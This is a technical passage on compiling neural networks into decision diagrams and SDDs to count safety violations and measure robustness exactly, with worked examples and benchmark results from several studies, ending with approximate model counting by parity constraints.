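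Two running sums can share a node if every setting of the remaining inputs gives the same output for both. In the neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, the sum after A and B is 0, 0.95, 1.15 or 2.10. The only remaining input, C, subtracts 1.05 if it is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The neuron never fires if the sum after A and B is below 0.52, and always fires if it is at least 1.57. In between, it fires exactly when C is 0. The sums 0.95 and 1.15 are both in this middle interval, so they can share a node. The compiler stores each node's interval, and when it reaches a new running sum, it first checks whether the sum falls inside a stored interval.

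This also bounds the size of the diagram. After k of n inputs, there are at most 2ᵏ running sums. The other n − k inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts, and all that matters about the running sum is which of those amounts would carry it over the threshold. If one amount is enough, so is any larger one, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 possibilities. The number of nodes at each level is at most the smaller of these two limits, which is largest halfway down. The diagram therefore has O(2^(n/2)) nodes and takes O(n2^(n/2)) time to build.

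For 30 binary inputs, the bound is 98,317 nodes, compared with about a billion rows in the truth table. When Chan and Darwiche compiled random classifiers with 30 inputs, the diagrams had 66,160 nodes on average with the inputs in random order and about 50,100 with the inputs sorted by influence. Classifiers learned from real data compiled more compactly. One for mushrooms, with 22 attributes and about 10¹⁴ possible cases, needed only 43,638 nodes, partly because many of its probabilities were 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche thought the method would be practical in general for up to 50 attributes. A neuron that takes all 256 pixels of a small image as input is far beyond that limit, since its bound exceeds 2¹²⁸ nodes, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

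### Whole-number weights

Whole-number weights allow a much better bound, because the running sums are then whole numbers too and many of them coincide. Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, work through the rule 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 6. The easiest way to follow the example is to start at 6 and subtract the weight of each input that equals 1.

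| Next input to test | Possible amounts left in the budget |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 |
| x₂ | 6 or 4 |
| x₃ | 6, 4, 3 or 1 |

With 6 left, the rule holds whatever x₃ is. With 4, 3 or 1 left, it holds only if x₃ is 0, so these three cases share one test. If x₁ is 1, both values of x₂ lead to that shared test, so x₂ doesn't need to be tested in that case, and the finished diagram has three tests.

The general construction is a table with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each possible value of the remaining threshold. Each cell tests its row's input. If the input is 0, the path goes straight down to the next row, and if it is 1, the path also moves sideways by that input's weight. Below the last row, every column is either true or false. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the threshold and all the weights. No remaining threshold can be further from zero than W, so the table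 has O(nW) cells, and each takes constant time to fill. Shi and colleagues present this as a known result and include a proof. For 256 inputs with weights of up to 100 in size, n times the sum of the weights' absolute values is at most about 6.6 million, which is manageable, unlike 2¹²⁸.

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so the compiler multiplies them by a constant such as 10 or 100 and drops any remaining decimals. Keeping too few digits can change the neuron's output. With one decimal digit, the example neuron becomes 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which has the same output as the original in all eight rows, and W is 35. With no decimal digits, it becomes A − C ≥ 0, which does not depend on B and fires even when all inputs are 0. With the backwards sensor, this neuron would stop the robot with probability 0.97, so the computed violation probability would be 0.03 instead of 0.098. The 0.03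 is exact only for the policy with the truncated neuron, so an engineer who wants to rely on it has to install that neuron in the robot.

The O(nW) bound does not make every neuron easy to compile, because W can be enormous. Compiling a neuron is NP-hard, and Abío and colleagues recount a 1994 proof that some threshold rules have exponentially large BDDs under every order of the inputs. But they proved that a rule whose weights are all powers of two has a BDD of polynomial size, even if those weights are large.

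Some of the difficult rules have no small d-DNNF circuit, even though d-DNNF circuits can be exponentially smaller than BDDs. De Colnet (2021) proved this in *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints*, using a rule with n² inputs arranged in a grid. The input in row i and column j has weight (2ⁱ + 2ʲ⁺ⁿ)/2, which in binary has exactly two 1s, one marking the row and one the column. Any choice of inputs with exactly one from every row and every column therefore adds up to exactly the threshold, 2²ⁿ − 1. There are n! such choices, and each decomposable part of a circuit can cover only a small share of them without also accepting sums that fall short. The circuit must therefore grow exponentially with n, even if it doesn't have to be deterministic. The weights also grow exponentially with n, and for a 10 by 10 grid the largest is already over half a million. The result is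 therefore compatible with the O(nW) bound and has little bearing on neurons whose weights have only two or three digits.

### Joining the neurons

A network of neurons can be harder to handle than any neuron in it. The robot's vote, for example, can also be computed by a network with two layers. Three hidden neurons fire if A + B ≥ 1, A + C ≥ 1 and B + C ≥ 1, and an output neuron fires if all three of them do. Each neuron has a tiny diagram. Wiring the diagrams together in the same way as the neurons gives a circuit for

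(A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C).

This is the version of the stopping rule for which multiplying probabilities gave 0.894 instead of 0.902. The joined circuit is no larger than the neurons' circuits combined, but unlike each neuron's own diagram, it is not decomposable, so it cannot be used for counting yet. Other questions about a network's behaviour are also difficult. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) considers nine kinds of question used to explain a classifier's decisions and finds that none is tractable for binarized networks in their original form.

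Shi and colleagues make the circuit tractable by compiling it into an SDD from the bottom up. The program starts with a trivial SDD for each input of the network. It then goes through the gates in order and builds an SDD for each one by applying the gate's operation (AND, OR or NOT) to the SDDs of its inputs. Applying AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of the two SDDs' sizes, and applying NOT takes time proportional to the size of the SDD.

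The principle is easiest to see with BDDs. To join two of them by AND, a program branches on the first variable in their shared order, joins the two diagrams that remain when the variable is true, and does the same for false. It stores the result for every pair of nodes, so it never joins the same pair twice. For example, joining (A OR B) to (A OR C) leaves nothing to satisfy if A is true and B AND C if A is false, so the result is true with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.956. Joining this result to (B OR C) leaves B OR C if A is true and B AND C if A is false, which gives the correct probability, 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.902.

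The finished SDD's only variables are the network's inputs. It does not represent the hidden neurons or the number of layers. Two networks with the same behaviour have equivalent SDDs, even if their weights differ. Joining SDDs can multiply their sizes, so even a network of small neurons may produce an SDD too large to store.

A policy with two actions needs only one output neuron, whose SDD can be joined directly to the SDD of the safety rule. With more actions, the network has several output neurons, and the compiler produces an SDD for each.

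### A study of handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tested the method on the USPS dataset of 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. They converted the images to black and white, which gave 256 binary inputs, and trained each network to tell two digits apart. The networks were convolutional, so a small filter, in effect a single neuron, moved across the image and applied the same weights at every position. The first layer used 3-by-3 filters, moving two pixels at a time, and reduced the image to a 7-by-7 grid. The second layer used 2-by-2 filters and reduced the grid to 3 by 3. A single output neuron then classified the image.

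In this design, a neuron in the first layer takes only nine pixels as input, so the compiler for real-valued weights could handle it without rounding. The SDDs in this part of the study are therefore exact. The same compiler could not handle an arbitrary neuron that takes all 256 pixels.

| Network | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
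| 1 or 2, Net 1 | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, Net 2 | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

A circuit of 203 nodes describes how Net 2 classifies every one of about 10⁷⁷ possible images. Such a small circuit suggests that the network has learned something fairly simple, and the study's closer analysis of the 0-or-1 network suggests the same. For one correctly classified 0, the SDD showed that the network would answer "0" as long as three particular white pixels stayed white, whatever the values of the other 253. Shi and colleagues then filled in the remaining pixels to draw something that looks like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also found pixels that never affect the answer. Some lie along the right and bottom edges, where no filter reaches them. Others are nearer the middle and feed only into a filter whose output makes no difference.

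Shi and colleagues mainly compared Net 1 and Net 2, which differ only in the random numbers used in training. They measured the robustness of each network. The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of pixels one would have to flip to change it, and a network's robustness is the average of this number over all possible images.

The robot example shows how to compute this without listing every input. The method starts with the set of four rows in which the robot stops and keeps only those that stay in the set whichever single sensor flips. This leaves the row where all three sensors fire, and repeating the step leaves nothing. So three of the stopping rows have robustness 1 and the fourth has robustness 2. The rows in which the robot drives on follow the same pattern, so the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2)/8 = 1.25. On an SDD, each round fixes variables, joins the results by AND, and then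 counts models. So many joins could have required too much computation, but here they were feasible. According to Shi and colleagues, an earlier method based on approximate counting had reached images of 10 by 10 pixels.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

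The networks differ by 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but on average it takes more than three times as many flipped pixels to change a decision by Net 1 as one by Net 2. Someone choosing on test accuracy alone would also have picked Net 1, but would not have known how much more robust it was. For some test images, flipping a single pixel changes Net 2's answer.

### Which images the average covers

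The averages of 11.77 and 3.62 give equal weight to all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Nearly all of these look like random noise, and handwritten digits are such a tiny fraction that they have practically no effect on the averages. On the test images, Net 1 is still ahead, but its robustness falls to 4.47 and its lead shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7. The test-image figure is probably more useful to anyone who plans to use the network on digits, even though it comes from a sample and the average over all images is exact.

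Weighted counting can correct for this if a good model of the inputs exists. For the robot, weighting the rows by the sensor probabilities raises the average robustness from 1.25 to 1.51 when an obstacle is present, because all three sensors often fire together. Weighting each pixel separately would not work for images, because neighbouring pixels in a digit depend on each other.

Another option is to study the network only on inputs close to a real image. Shih's thesis describes a method for this that predates the bottom-up compiler. The program starts with a guess at the decision diagram and corrects it using the answers to two kinds of question, rather than translating the neurons one by one. The procedure is based on an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time.

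- What is the output for this input? The program runs the network to find out.
- Is this diagram correct? The program turns both the network and the diagram into formulas and has a satisfiability solver look for an input on which they disagree.

Each time the solver finds a disagreement, the program uses it to split one of the diagram's nodes in two, then tries again. The search ends when the solver proves that there is no disagreement, which means the diagram is correct. The formula for the network comes from *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018), which gave the first exact translation of a deep neural network into Boolean logic.

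Shih restricted the solver to images within a set number of pixel flips of a chosen image. The table gives the diagram sizes for a convolutional network that distinguishes 0 from 8 in 16-by-16-pixel images with 97 per cent accuracy. The chosen images were a 0, an 8 and a drawing of a smile, and each compilation had a time limit of one hour.

| Flips allowed | Images in the region | Nodes around the 0 | Nodes around the 8 | Nodes around the smile |
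|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,796,417 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 4 | 177,589,057 | 12 | 64 | 622 |
| 5 | 8,987,138,113 | 220 | 573 | 3,269 |
| 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 1,469 | 3,345 | – |

A diagram with no nodes means that the network gives the same answer throughout the region, so no change of up to three pixels can make it misread this 0 or this 8. Within six flips of the 0, the network answers "8" for exactly 20,413,779 images, about 0.005 per cent of the region. Within six flips of the 8, it misreads 181,664,350 images, or about 0.05 per cent. If every image in the region is equally likely, dividing each count by the size of its region gives the exact probability that a small change alters the answer. However, nearly 98 per cent of the images within six flips differ from the original in exactly six pixels, so these probabilities give very little information about the effect of one or two faulty pixels.

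Errors within six flips are about nine times as common around the 8 as around the 0, a difference that a yes-or-no verifier would not have shown. The diagram around the smile grew fastest. Shih suggests this may be because the network's behaviour is less orderly on a kind of image it was never trained on.

Asking questions becomes much slower as the diagram grows. A final diagram with N nodes takes N checks by the solver and about 6N² runs of the network, so the 1,469-node diagram around the 0 took roughly 13 million runs. Compiling the region within six pixel flips of the 8 took 3,486 seconds, just under an hour. Shih found fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes all the signals of the layer before it, even harder to compile, and had to shrink the images to 8 by 8 pixels for them. The bottom-up compiler covers all possible images at once, at least for the networks in the later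 study. A program can still use the resulting SDD to answer questions about a region, because "at most six pixels differ from this image" is a counting rule with a small diagram that can be joined to the SDD.

### Which network the number describes

Both studies trained their convolutional networks with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, then replaced the sigmoids with step functions before compilation, keeping the weights. Training used sigmoids because a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, which gives the training algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

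Replacing sigmoids with steps can change a network's decisions. Suppose two hidden neurons are each 0.2 above their thresholds, and the output neuron adds their signals and needs a total of 1.5 to fire. With sigmoids, each signal is about 0.55, so the total is about 1.10 and the output neuron doesn't reach its threshold. With steps, each signal is 1, so the total is 2 and the output neuron fires. The exact figures above are all for networks with steps. They would apply to a working system only if it also used steps, and its accuracy would then have to be measured with steps too.

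Truncating the weights has a similar effect, and Shi and colleagues measured how it affects accuracy and diagram size. They trained single neurons with all 256 pixels as inputs to distinguish images of 0 from images of 1, starting from ten different sets of random numbers, and compiled them by the whole-number method, keeping different numbers of digits in the weights. Average test accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit and 98.6 per cent with two. Each extra digit multiplies the weights, and therefore W, by ten, so the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits. At five digits, all ten compilations ran out of memory. The results were similar when averaged over all 45 pairs of digit classes.

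The accuracy results of Shi and colleagues support their conclusion that good predictions do not need high precision, but accuracy is weaker evidence of safety. A truncated neuron can match the original on almost every test image and still differ from it on the rare inputs that break a safety rule, as the robot's neuron did when it lost its last decimal digit. The safest course is to test, compile and deploy the truncated network as the policy.

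Networks trained from the start with weights of −1 and 1 avoid the problem. Only their thresholds need rounding, and rounding a threshold up to the next whole number changes no output because the sums are always whole numbers. A later tool, BDD4BNN, builds decision diagrams for networks of this type.

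## How large a network can be compiled?

Networks whose weights and signals are all −1 or 1 suit compilation well, because each neuron only has to count. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this property in *BDD4BNN* to build decision diagrams for networks that recognise handwritten digits. The largest network they compiled over all possible images had 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons, and their tool failed on one with 64 inputs and only 10 hidden neurons. When they considered only images within a few pixel flips of a given image, they could compile networks with 784 inputs. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether compilation will succeed.

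### From neurons to layers

The tool first turns every neuron into a rule of the form "at least k of these n literals are true". The literal for an input x is x if its weight is 1 and ¬x if its weight is −1, so it is true when the input agrees with the weight. If a of the n inputs agree, the weighted sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n. The neuron adds a bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts a mean μ, divides by a spread σ, multiplies by a factor α and adds a shift γ. If α is positive, the result is at least 0 exactly when

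a ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α),

and rounding the right-hand side up gives k. For example, a neuron with 64 inputs, μ = 3, b = 0, γ = 0.5, σ = 8 and α = 2 fires if at least 33 inputs agree with their weights. If α is negative, the rule counts disagreements instead.

The diagram for such a rule is a grid. A path through it moves down one row for each true literal and right one column for each false one. It ends in "true" after k true literals and in "false" after n − k + 1 false ones. The grid therefore has k(n − k + 1) tests, which is 1,056 for the neuron above. These diagrams are quick to build. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, reports building one for the rule "at most 200 of 784 pixels differ from this image" in 0.06 seconds, compared with almost 19 minutes for an older method.

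The network picks the class with the highest score, and the tool encodes this choice by comparing the classes in pairs. Only hidden neurons whose weights differ between two classes affect which one scores higher, so each comparison is again a rule of the form "at least k literals are true". Ten classes need 90 such rules, and a policy with five possible actions would need 20. The tool builds a separate diagram for each class. For a policy, an engineer could use these diagrams to count the observations that lead to a particular wrong action.

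To describe a whole layer, the tool gives each hidden neuron a variable and builds a relation between the layer's inputs and outputs. In the two-layer version of the robot's vote, call the hidden neurons H₁, H₂ and H₃. Writing ⇔ for "has the same truth value as", the relation is

(H₁ ⇔ (A OR B)) AND (H₂ ⇔ (A OR C)) AND (H₃ ⇔ (B OR C)).

The eight observations produce only five hidden patterns.

| Sensors that fire | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
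|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only sensor 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only sensor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only sensor 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two or three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tool compiles the next layer for only these five of the eight patterns. It then joins the two layers' relations by AND and removes the hidden variables, which leaves a diagram over only the sensors. Removing the hidden variables causes no double counting, because each observation determines their values.

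### Where the diagrams grow

Each neuron has a small diagram, but the diagram for a whole layer can be enormous. Halfway through its 64 inputs, a single neuron's diagram needs at most 33 nodes, one for each possible number of agreements so far. In a diagram for ten neurons with different weights, two settings of the first 32 inputs can share a node only if all ten neurons respond identically to whatever follows. Ten counts with 33 possible values each allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, far more than the 4.3 billion settings of 32 binary inputs, so the counts no longer guarantee that any two settings can share a node.

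The diagrams also grow with the number of hidden patterns. The inputs come before the hidden variables, so the relation needs a separate node for every hidden pattern that some input produces. The maximum number of patterns rises from 1,024 with ten hidden neurons to about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

The 2023 paper tests this second source on a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. The tool took 0.42 seconds to cover all images within two flips of a handwritten 0. Zhang and colleagues then switched off the step that discards unreachable patterns, so the tool had to describe each later layer for every pattern, reachable or not. Without that step, the same task ran past eight hours or exhausted 256 GB of memory, even with 39 parallel workers.

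### All possible inputs

In 2021, compiling the 36-input network over its full input space took about three hours (10,925 seconds) and produced about 153 million nodes. The 64-input network did not finish compiling within the eight-hour limit. The 2023 version can build different parts of a layer in parallel. The table shows its results for networks that distinguish all ten digits.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Time, original method | Time, 39 workers | Nodes |
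|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.88% | 1.2 s | 0.26 s | 16,834 |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.14% | 31 s | 0.96 s | 19,535 |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.67% | 425 s | 13 s | 5,071,376 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 10,947 s | 111 s | 153,448,311 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | over 8 hours | over 8 hours | – |

The new version was about a hundred times faster on the 36-input network. Changes to the software made it 4.5 times faster with a single worker, and adding more workers gave a further factor of 22. This was still not enough to compile the 64-input network. If each additional input doubles the work, a hundredfold speed-up allows fewer than seven more inputs in the same time.

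The networks that compiled are also poor classifiers. The 36-input network classifies only 27 per cent of its images correctly, partly because they have just 6 by 6 pixels. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

At this size, running the network on every possible input would be faster than compiling it if someone needs only one number. The 36 inputs have about 69 billion possible settings. At a billion settings a second, running the network on all of them would take 69 seconds, whereas compiling it took 39 workers 111 seconds. Compilation becomes worthwhile when the probabilities change, because each new evaluation visits only 153 million nodes, about 1/450 of the number of settings.

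### A few flips from one image

The results are much better if the question concerns only inputs close to one image. The condition "at most r pixels differ from this image" is itself a counting rule, so the tool first builds a diagram for this condition, then compiles the network only for the images that satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks with ten images each. All 80 cases succeeded for r up to 4, 75 for r = 5 and 48 for r = 6.

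| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Average time, 4 flips | Cases completed, 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | 0.11 s | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 73.25% | 109 s | 5 of 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 75.16% | 653 s | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.10% | 45 s | 9 of 10 |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.37% | 1,429 s | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 80.63% | 101 s | 5 of 10 |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.23% | 6.6 s | 10 of 10 |
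| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 86.95% | 17 s | 9 of 10 |

The networks with the most inputs were among the easiest to compile, although their regions were by far the largest. About 3 × 10¹⁴ images lie within six flips of a 784-pixel image, compared with 1.3 billion for a 100-pixel image. The networks with 100 neurons in a layer were the hardest, and the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor, according to the paper. Results from the 2023 version support this. With 39 workers and five flips, a 784-input network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons compiled for two of ten images. The network with four layers of 50 compiled for all ten, in 272 seconds on average.

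A likely reason why having many inputs does so little harm is that flipping r inputs changes a neuron's number of agreements by at most r. If the count for the original image is more than r from the threshold, the neuron gives the same output throughout the region, so it adds no new hidden patterns. If agreements were as random as coin tosses, a neuron's count would typically vary by about 5 with 100 inputs and by about 14 with 784. Six flips would then leave a larger share of neurons unchanged in the network with 784 inputs. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, use the same fact to fix the values of neurons before they search for a counterexample.

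Translating the neurons directly is also far faster than the question-and-answer method in Shih's thesis. The 2023 paper compares the two on one of Shih's networks, which has 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. For the region within five flips of the smile drawing, Shih's method took 25,645 seconds, about seven hours, and direct translation took 0.09 seconds. The two methods produced diagrams of similar size.

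Zhang and colleagues used the circuits for regions to show that, on eight of the ten images, no change of up to six pixels causes the most accurate network in the table to make an error. The network misreads one of the other two images even without any change. The last image is a 1, and some changes of up to two pixels make the network misread it, always as a 2.

A region is enough for computing a useful violation probability only if it contains most of the inputs the policy will encounter. Suppose a device has 100 binary sensors, each independently giving a wrong reading with probability 0.01. The probability that at most four readings are wrong is 0.9966, so a circuit for the region within four flips of the correct readings gives sound bounds only 0.0034 apart. With 784 sensors and the same error rate, the probability of at most six wrong readings is only about 0.33. A circuit for the region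 within six flips would then give bounds about 0.67 apart, which is too wide for most purposes.

### Local connections and treewidth

The convolutional digit networks in the previous section, with 256 inputs, compiled over their full input space, but the fully connected network with 64 inputs did not. This may be because each neuron in a convolutional network takes only a few neighbouring pixels as input, so its formula has a small treewidth.

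Treewidth is defined on a graph that has a point for each constraint and each variable, with a line from each constraint to every variable it contains. An arrangement of this graph puts the points into groups, called bags, and connects the bags in a tree. Any two points joined by a line must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given point must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. A graph that is itself a tree has treewidth 1. The robot's rule (A OR B) AND (A OR C) AND (B OR C) gives a ring of six points, which has treewidth 2.

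A small treewidth helps because a program can work through the tree one bag at a time. Only the points in the current bag connect the part it has finished to the part that remains.

By this measure, however, the two networks are about equally complex. In the fully connected one, all ten hidden neurons connect to all 64 inputs. Bags that hold the ten neurons and one input at a time give a width of 10, and no arrangement gives a smaller width. In the convolutional networks, sweeping a band of neighbouring neurons across the image gives a width of about 12. Small treewidth alone therefore cannot explain why only one of them compiled.

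The theorem of de Colnet and colleagues also depends on the width w of each constraint's own diagram, which is the largest number of nodes the diagram needs for any one variable, in the worst order of the variables. Their method's running time grows exponentially with both w and the treewidth, but polynomially with the size of the system when both are fixed. An OR of literals has width 2 however long it is, and a constraint on nine pixels has width at most 2⁹ however large the image is. But the width of "at least k of n literals" grows with the smaller of k and n − k. The diagram for a neuron whose threshold k is near n/2 therefore gets wider as the neuron gets more inputs, so the theorem gives no guarantee for fully connected layers of such neurons.

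Any method that compiles to structured d-DNNFs, a kind of circuit that includes SDDs, can face this problem. De Colnet and colleagues also constructed systems of constraints with treewidth of about t for which every such circuit has size at least (n/t) raised to a power proportional to t. The widths of these constraints grow with n. The systems encode the search for t points in a graph that are all connected to one another, so the proof does not show that trained networks are equally hard to compile.

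The theorem thus distinguishes between the two designs as they grow, but it is little help in estimating the time needed for a network of a particular size. With w as high as 512 and a treewidth of 12, its upper bound on time is astronomically large.

The layout of the convolutional networks gives a more useful estimate. Each neuron in the second layer depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The nine patches form three columns, and neighbouring columns share one line of 13 pixels. Once a program has processed two columns, the rest of the calculation depends only on the 13 shared pixels and the outputs of six neurons. This leaves at most 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, cases to distinguish. The fully connected network cannot be split this way. After a program has read any half of the inputs, all ten neurons may still be undecided, and up to 4.3 billion cases may need separate nodes.

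Local connections are therefore a good part of the explanation, but the trained weights matter too. The two networks that distinguished 1 from 2 had identical connections, yet one's SDD had more than six times as many nodes as the other's. The convolutional networks also had only two classes instead of ten and were compiled with a different compiler, but Shih's difficulty with fully connected networks still supports the role of local connections. A cleaner test would train locally and fully connected networks on the same images and compile both with the same compiler.

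### More bits per number

Binarized networks lose some accuracy, so exact counts for networks with more precise numbers would be useful. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, a tool that counts misclassified inputs for networks with 8-bit numbers without compiling a circuit. Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs zero, the largest 8-bit value, or something in between. VerQ2 goes through the combinations of these cases, uses a solver to discard the impossible ones, and counts the misclassified inputs in each of the rest. Downing and colleagues got the best results when the solver did this counting by listing the misclassified inputs one at a time.

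The 160 tests of VerQ2 used 16 networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. The networks had between 15 and 70 hidden neurons. In each test, 11 of the measurements could vary within a small range, and the regions in the listed examples contained around three billion inputs. VerQ2 counted the misclassified inputs exactly within 30 minutes in 119 tests. In 114 of these, the count was zero, so a yes-or-no verifier would have been just as informative. In the other 41 tests, the count was incomplete, so VerQ2 could give only a lower bound.

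The five nonzero exact counts include cases that random testing would probably miss. In one region, the network misclassified 374 of 2,951,578,112 inputs, or about one in eight million. The solver runs once for each misclassified input, so this method works best for networks that rarely fail. VerQ2 also doesn't produce a circuit that can be reused to answer later questions.

Downing and colleagues also show how much a regional count depends on the region. Around one patient's data, a network with 84 per cent accuracy misclassified 12 of 1,089 inputs, while one with 89 per cent accuracy misclassified 273. But averaged over 11 regions, the more accurate network was more robust, classifying 95.4 per cent of inputs correctly against 90.4 per cent for the other.

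### Networks made of logic gates

Another remedy is to train a network that is already a logical circuit. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which every neuron is a two-input gate, such as AND or XOR. The connections are random and fixed, and training selects one of the 16 possible gates for each neuron. During training, each neuron is a smooth mixture of all 16 gates, so gradient descent can adjust it.

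Such a network needs no rounding or counting rules for its hidden neurons. The networks in the study had three layers, so each output depends on at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 binary inputs and has a tiny diagram. The class scores still require counting, however, because each score is the number of that class's outputs that are true. In a network with two classes and 300 gates in the last layer, each score is the sum of 150 small formulas that share inputs in a random pattern. The diagrams for the scores may therefore grow as they do for a wide binarized layer.

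Kresse and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, without any counting. They checked, for example, whether two people who differ only in ethnicity could receive different predictions when the network is confident about one of them. Their data were personal records on subjects such as credit, income and criminal justice. Searches for the lowest confidence level that rules this out finished within eight hours for every network except the larger ones trained on German credit data. These results are encouraging for yes-or-no verification, but they do not show that a compiler could turn the networks into circuits of manageable size.

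### More machines

The distributed compiler dkc increases the memory and computing power available. With a 15-minute limit, Xu and colleagues compiled 113 formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition using dkc with 127 workers, and 76 using d4 alone. With a single worker, dkc compiled only 69, because dividing up the problem adds overhead. Some formulas took longer on the full cluster than with d4, probably because splitting them disrupted the variable order that had allowed d4 to find a compact circuit. Xu and colleagues do not identify any of the formulas as neural networks, so the gain for compiled policies is unknown.

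Yes-or-no verification is still more practical for larger binarized networks. Kim and Luedtke's test networks have 784 inputs with 256 grey levels each, and the largest has hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. Its error rate is 2.32 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for the best network in the BDD4BNN study. Kim and Luedtke only check whether a small change can cause an error, so their solver can stop at the first counterexample.

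### Control policies

All the networks in these studies classify inputs such as images, medical measurements or personal records. None of the studies compiled a binarized or logic-gate control policy, for aircraft collision avoidance or any other task, and counted its violations. How well the method works for such policies can therefore so far only be estimated.

A controller may have far fewer inputs than an image classifier. If it receives five measurements of seven bits each, it has 35 binary inputs, one fewer than the largest network that BDD4BNN compiled in full. But it would probably need wider hidden layers than that network's, which had 15 and 10 neurons, and layer width limited compilation most. The bits of one measurement also depend on each other, so a realistic distribution of inputs would require extra variables in the formula.

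Such a controller may not need compilation for a single decision. Its 35 bits have about 34 billion settings, which a program could list in about 34 seconds at a billion per second. If each measurement had only 20 levels, there would be 3.2 million cases. Listing every case becomes infeasible when a policy reads dozens of separate sensors, or when the safety property concerns a run of many steps.

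## Can model counters go further without storing a circuit, and can their counts be trusted?

Someone who needs only one number does not need to store a circuit, and for wide networks the circuit often exhausts the memory. Exact model counters such as Ganak run much the same search as the compiler d4 but keep only the subtotals. Approximate counters save more work by listing a small random share of the models and scaling up the count, so they can handle formulas with far too many models to list.

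### Cutting the models into cells

A parity constraint requires an even or odd number of certain variables to be true. To draw one at random, a program tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, and another to choose even or odd. Any given model then satisfies the constraint with probability ½. Adding one to a formula therefore keeps about half of its models, and adding m keeps about one in 2ᵐ. The counter adds constraints until a satisfiability solver can list every model that remains. If n models remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ.

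Suppose a million inputs violate a safety property. Fourteen parity constraints leave a cell containing about 61 of them on average. If the solver finds 58 in the cell, the estimate is 58 × 2¹⁴ = 950,272.

Fixing the values of 14 variables would also cut the input space into 2¹⁴ cells, but many could contain no violations, because violations tend to cluster. For example, if a network fails only when a certain pixel is white, and that pixel is one of the 14 variables, every cell in which it is black is empty. Random parity constraints spread violations more evenly, because whether one model satisfies a constraint is independent of whether another does. If a cell contains μ models on average, the standard deviation is therefore at most √μ. For an average of 61, that is about 8 models, or 13 per cent.

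The robot example is small enough that we can try every possible constraint. Its violation formula has four models, one in which all three sensors are silent and three in which exactly one fires. There are eight ways to choose which sensors the constraint includes, and each choice has an even and an odd version.

| Sensors in the constraint | Ways to choose them | Models left if even | Estimate | Models left if odd | Estimate |
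|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The average estimate over all 16 constraints is 4, the true count. Ten of the 16 give an estimate of 4 or 6, so a single trial is within a factor of 1.8 of that count with probability 0.625. The median of five independent trials is within that factor with probability 0.82. This is why approximate counters repeat the procedure and take the median.

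The usual guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. If N is the true count and r the estimate, then

Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a PAC guarantee, but its error is relative instead of absolute. With the common settings ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a true count of 1,000 gives an estimate between 556 and 1,800 at least 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who wants evidence that at most 1 per cent of inputs are unsafe needs an estimate below 0.56 per cent, since the true share may be 1.8 times the estimate. The same factor applies to very rare violations, which random testing would probably miss. Reducing ε requires larger cells, and reducing δ requires more repetitions.

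### Inputs with unequal probabilities

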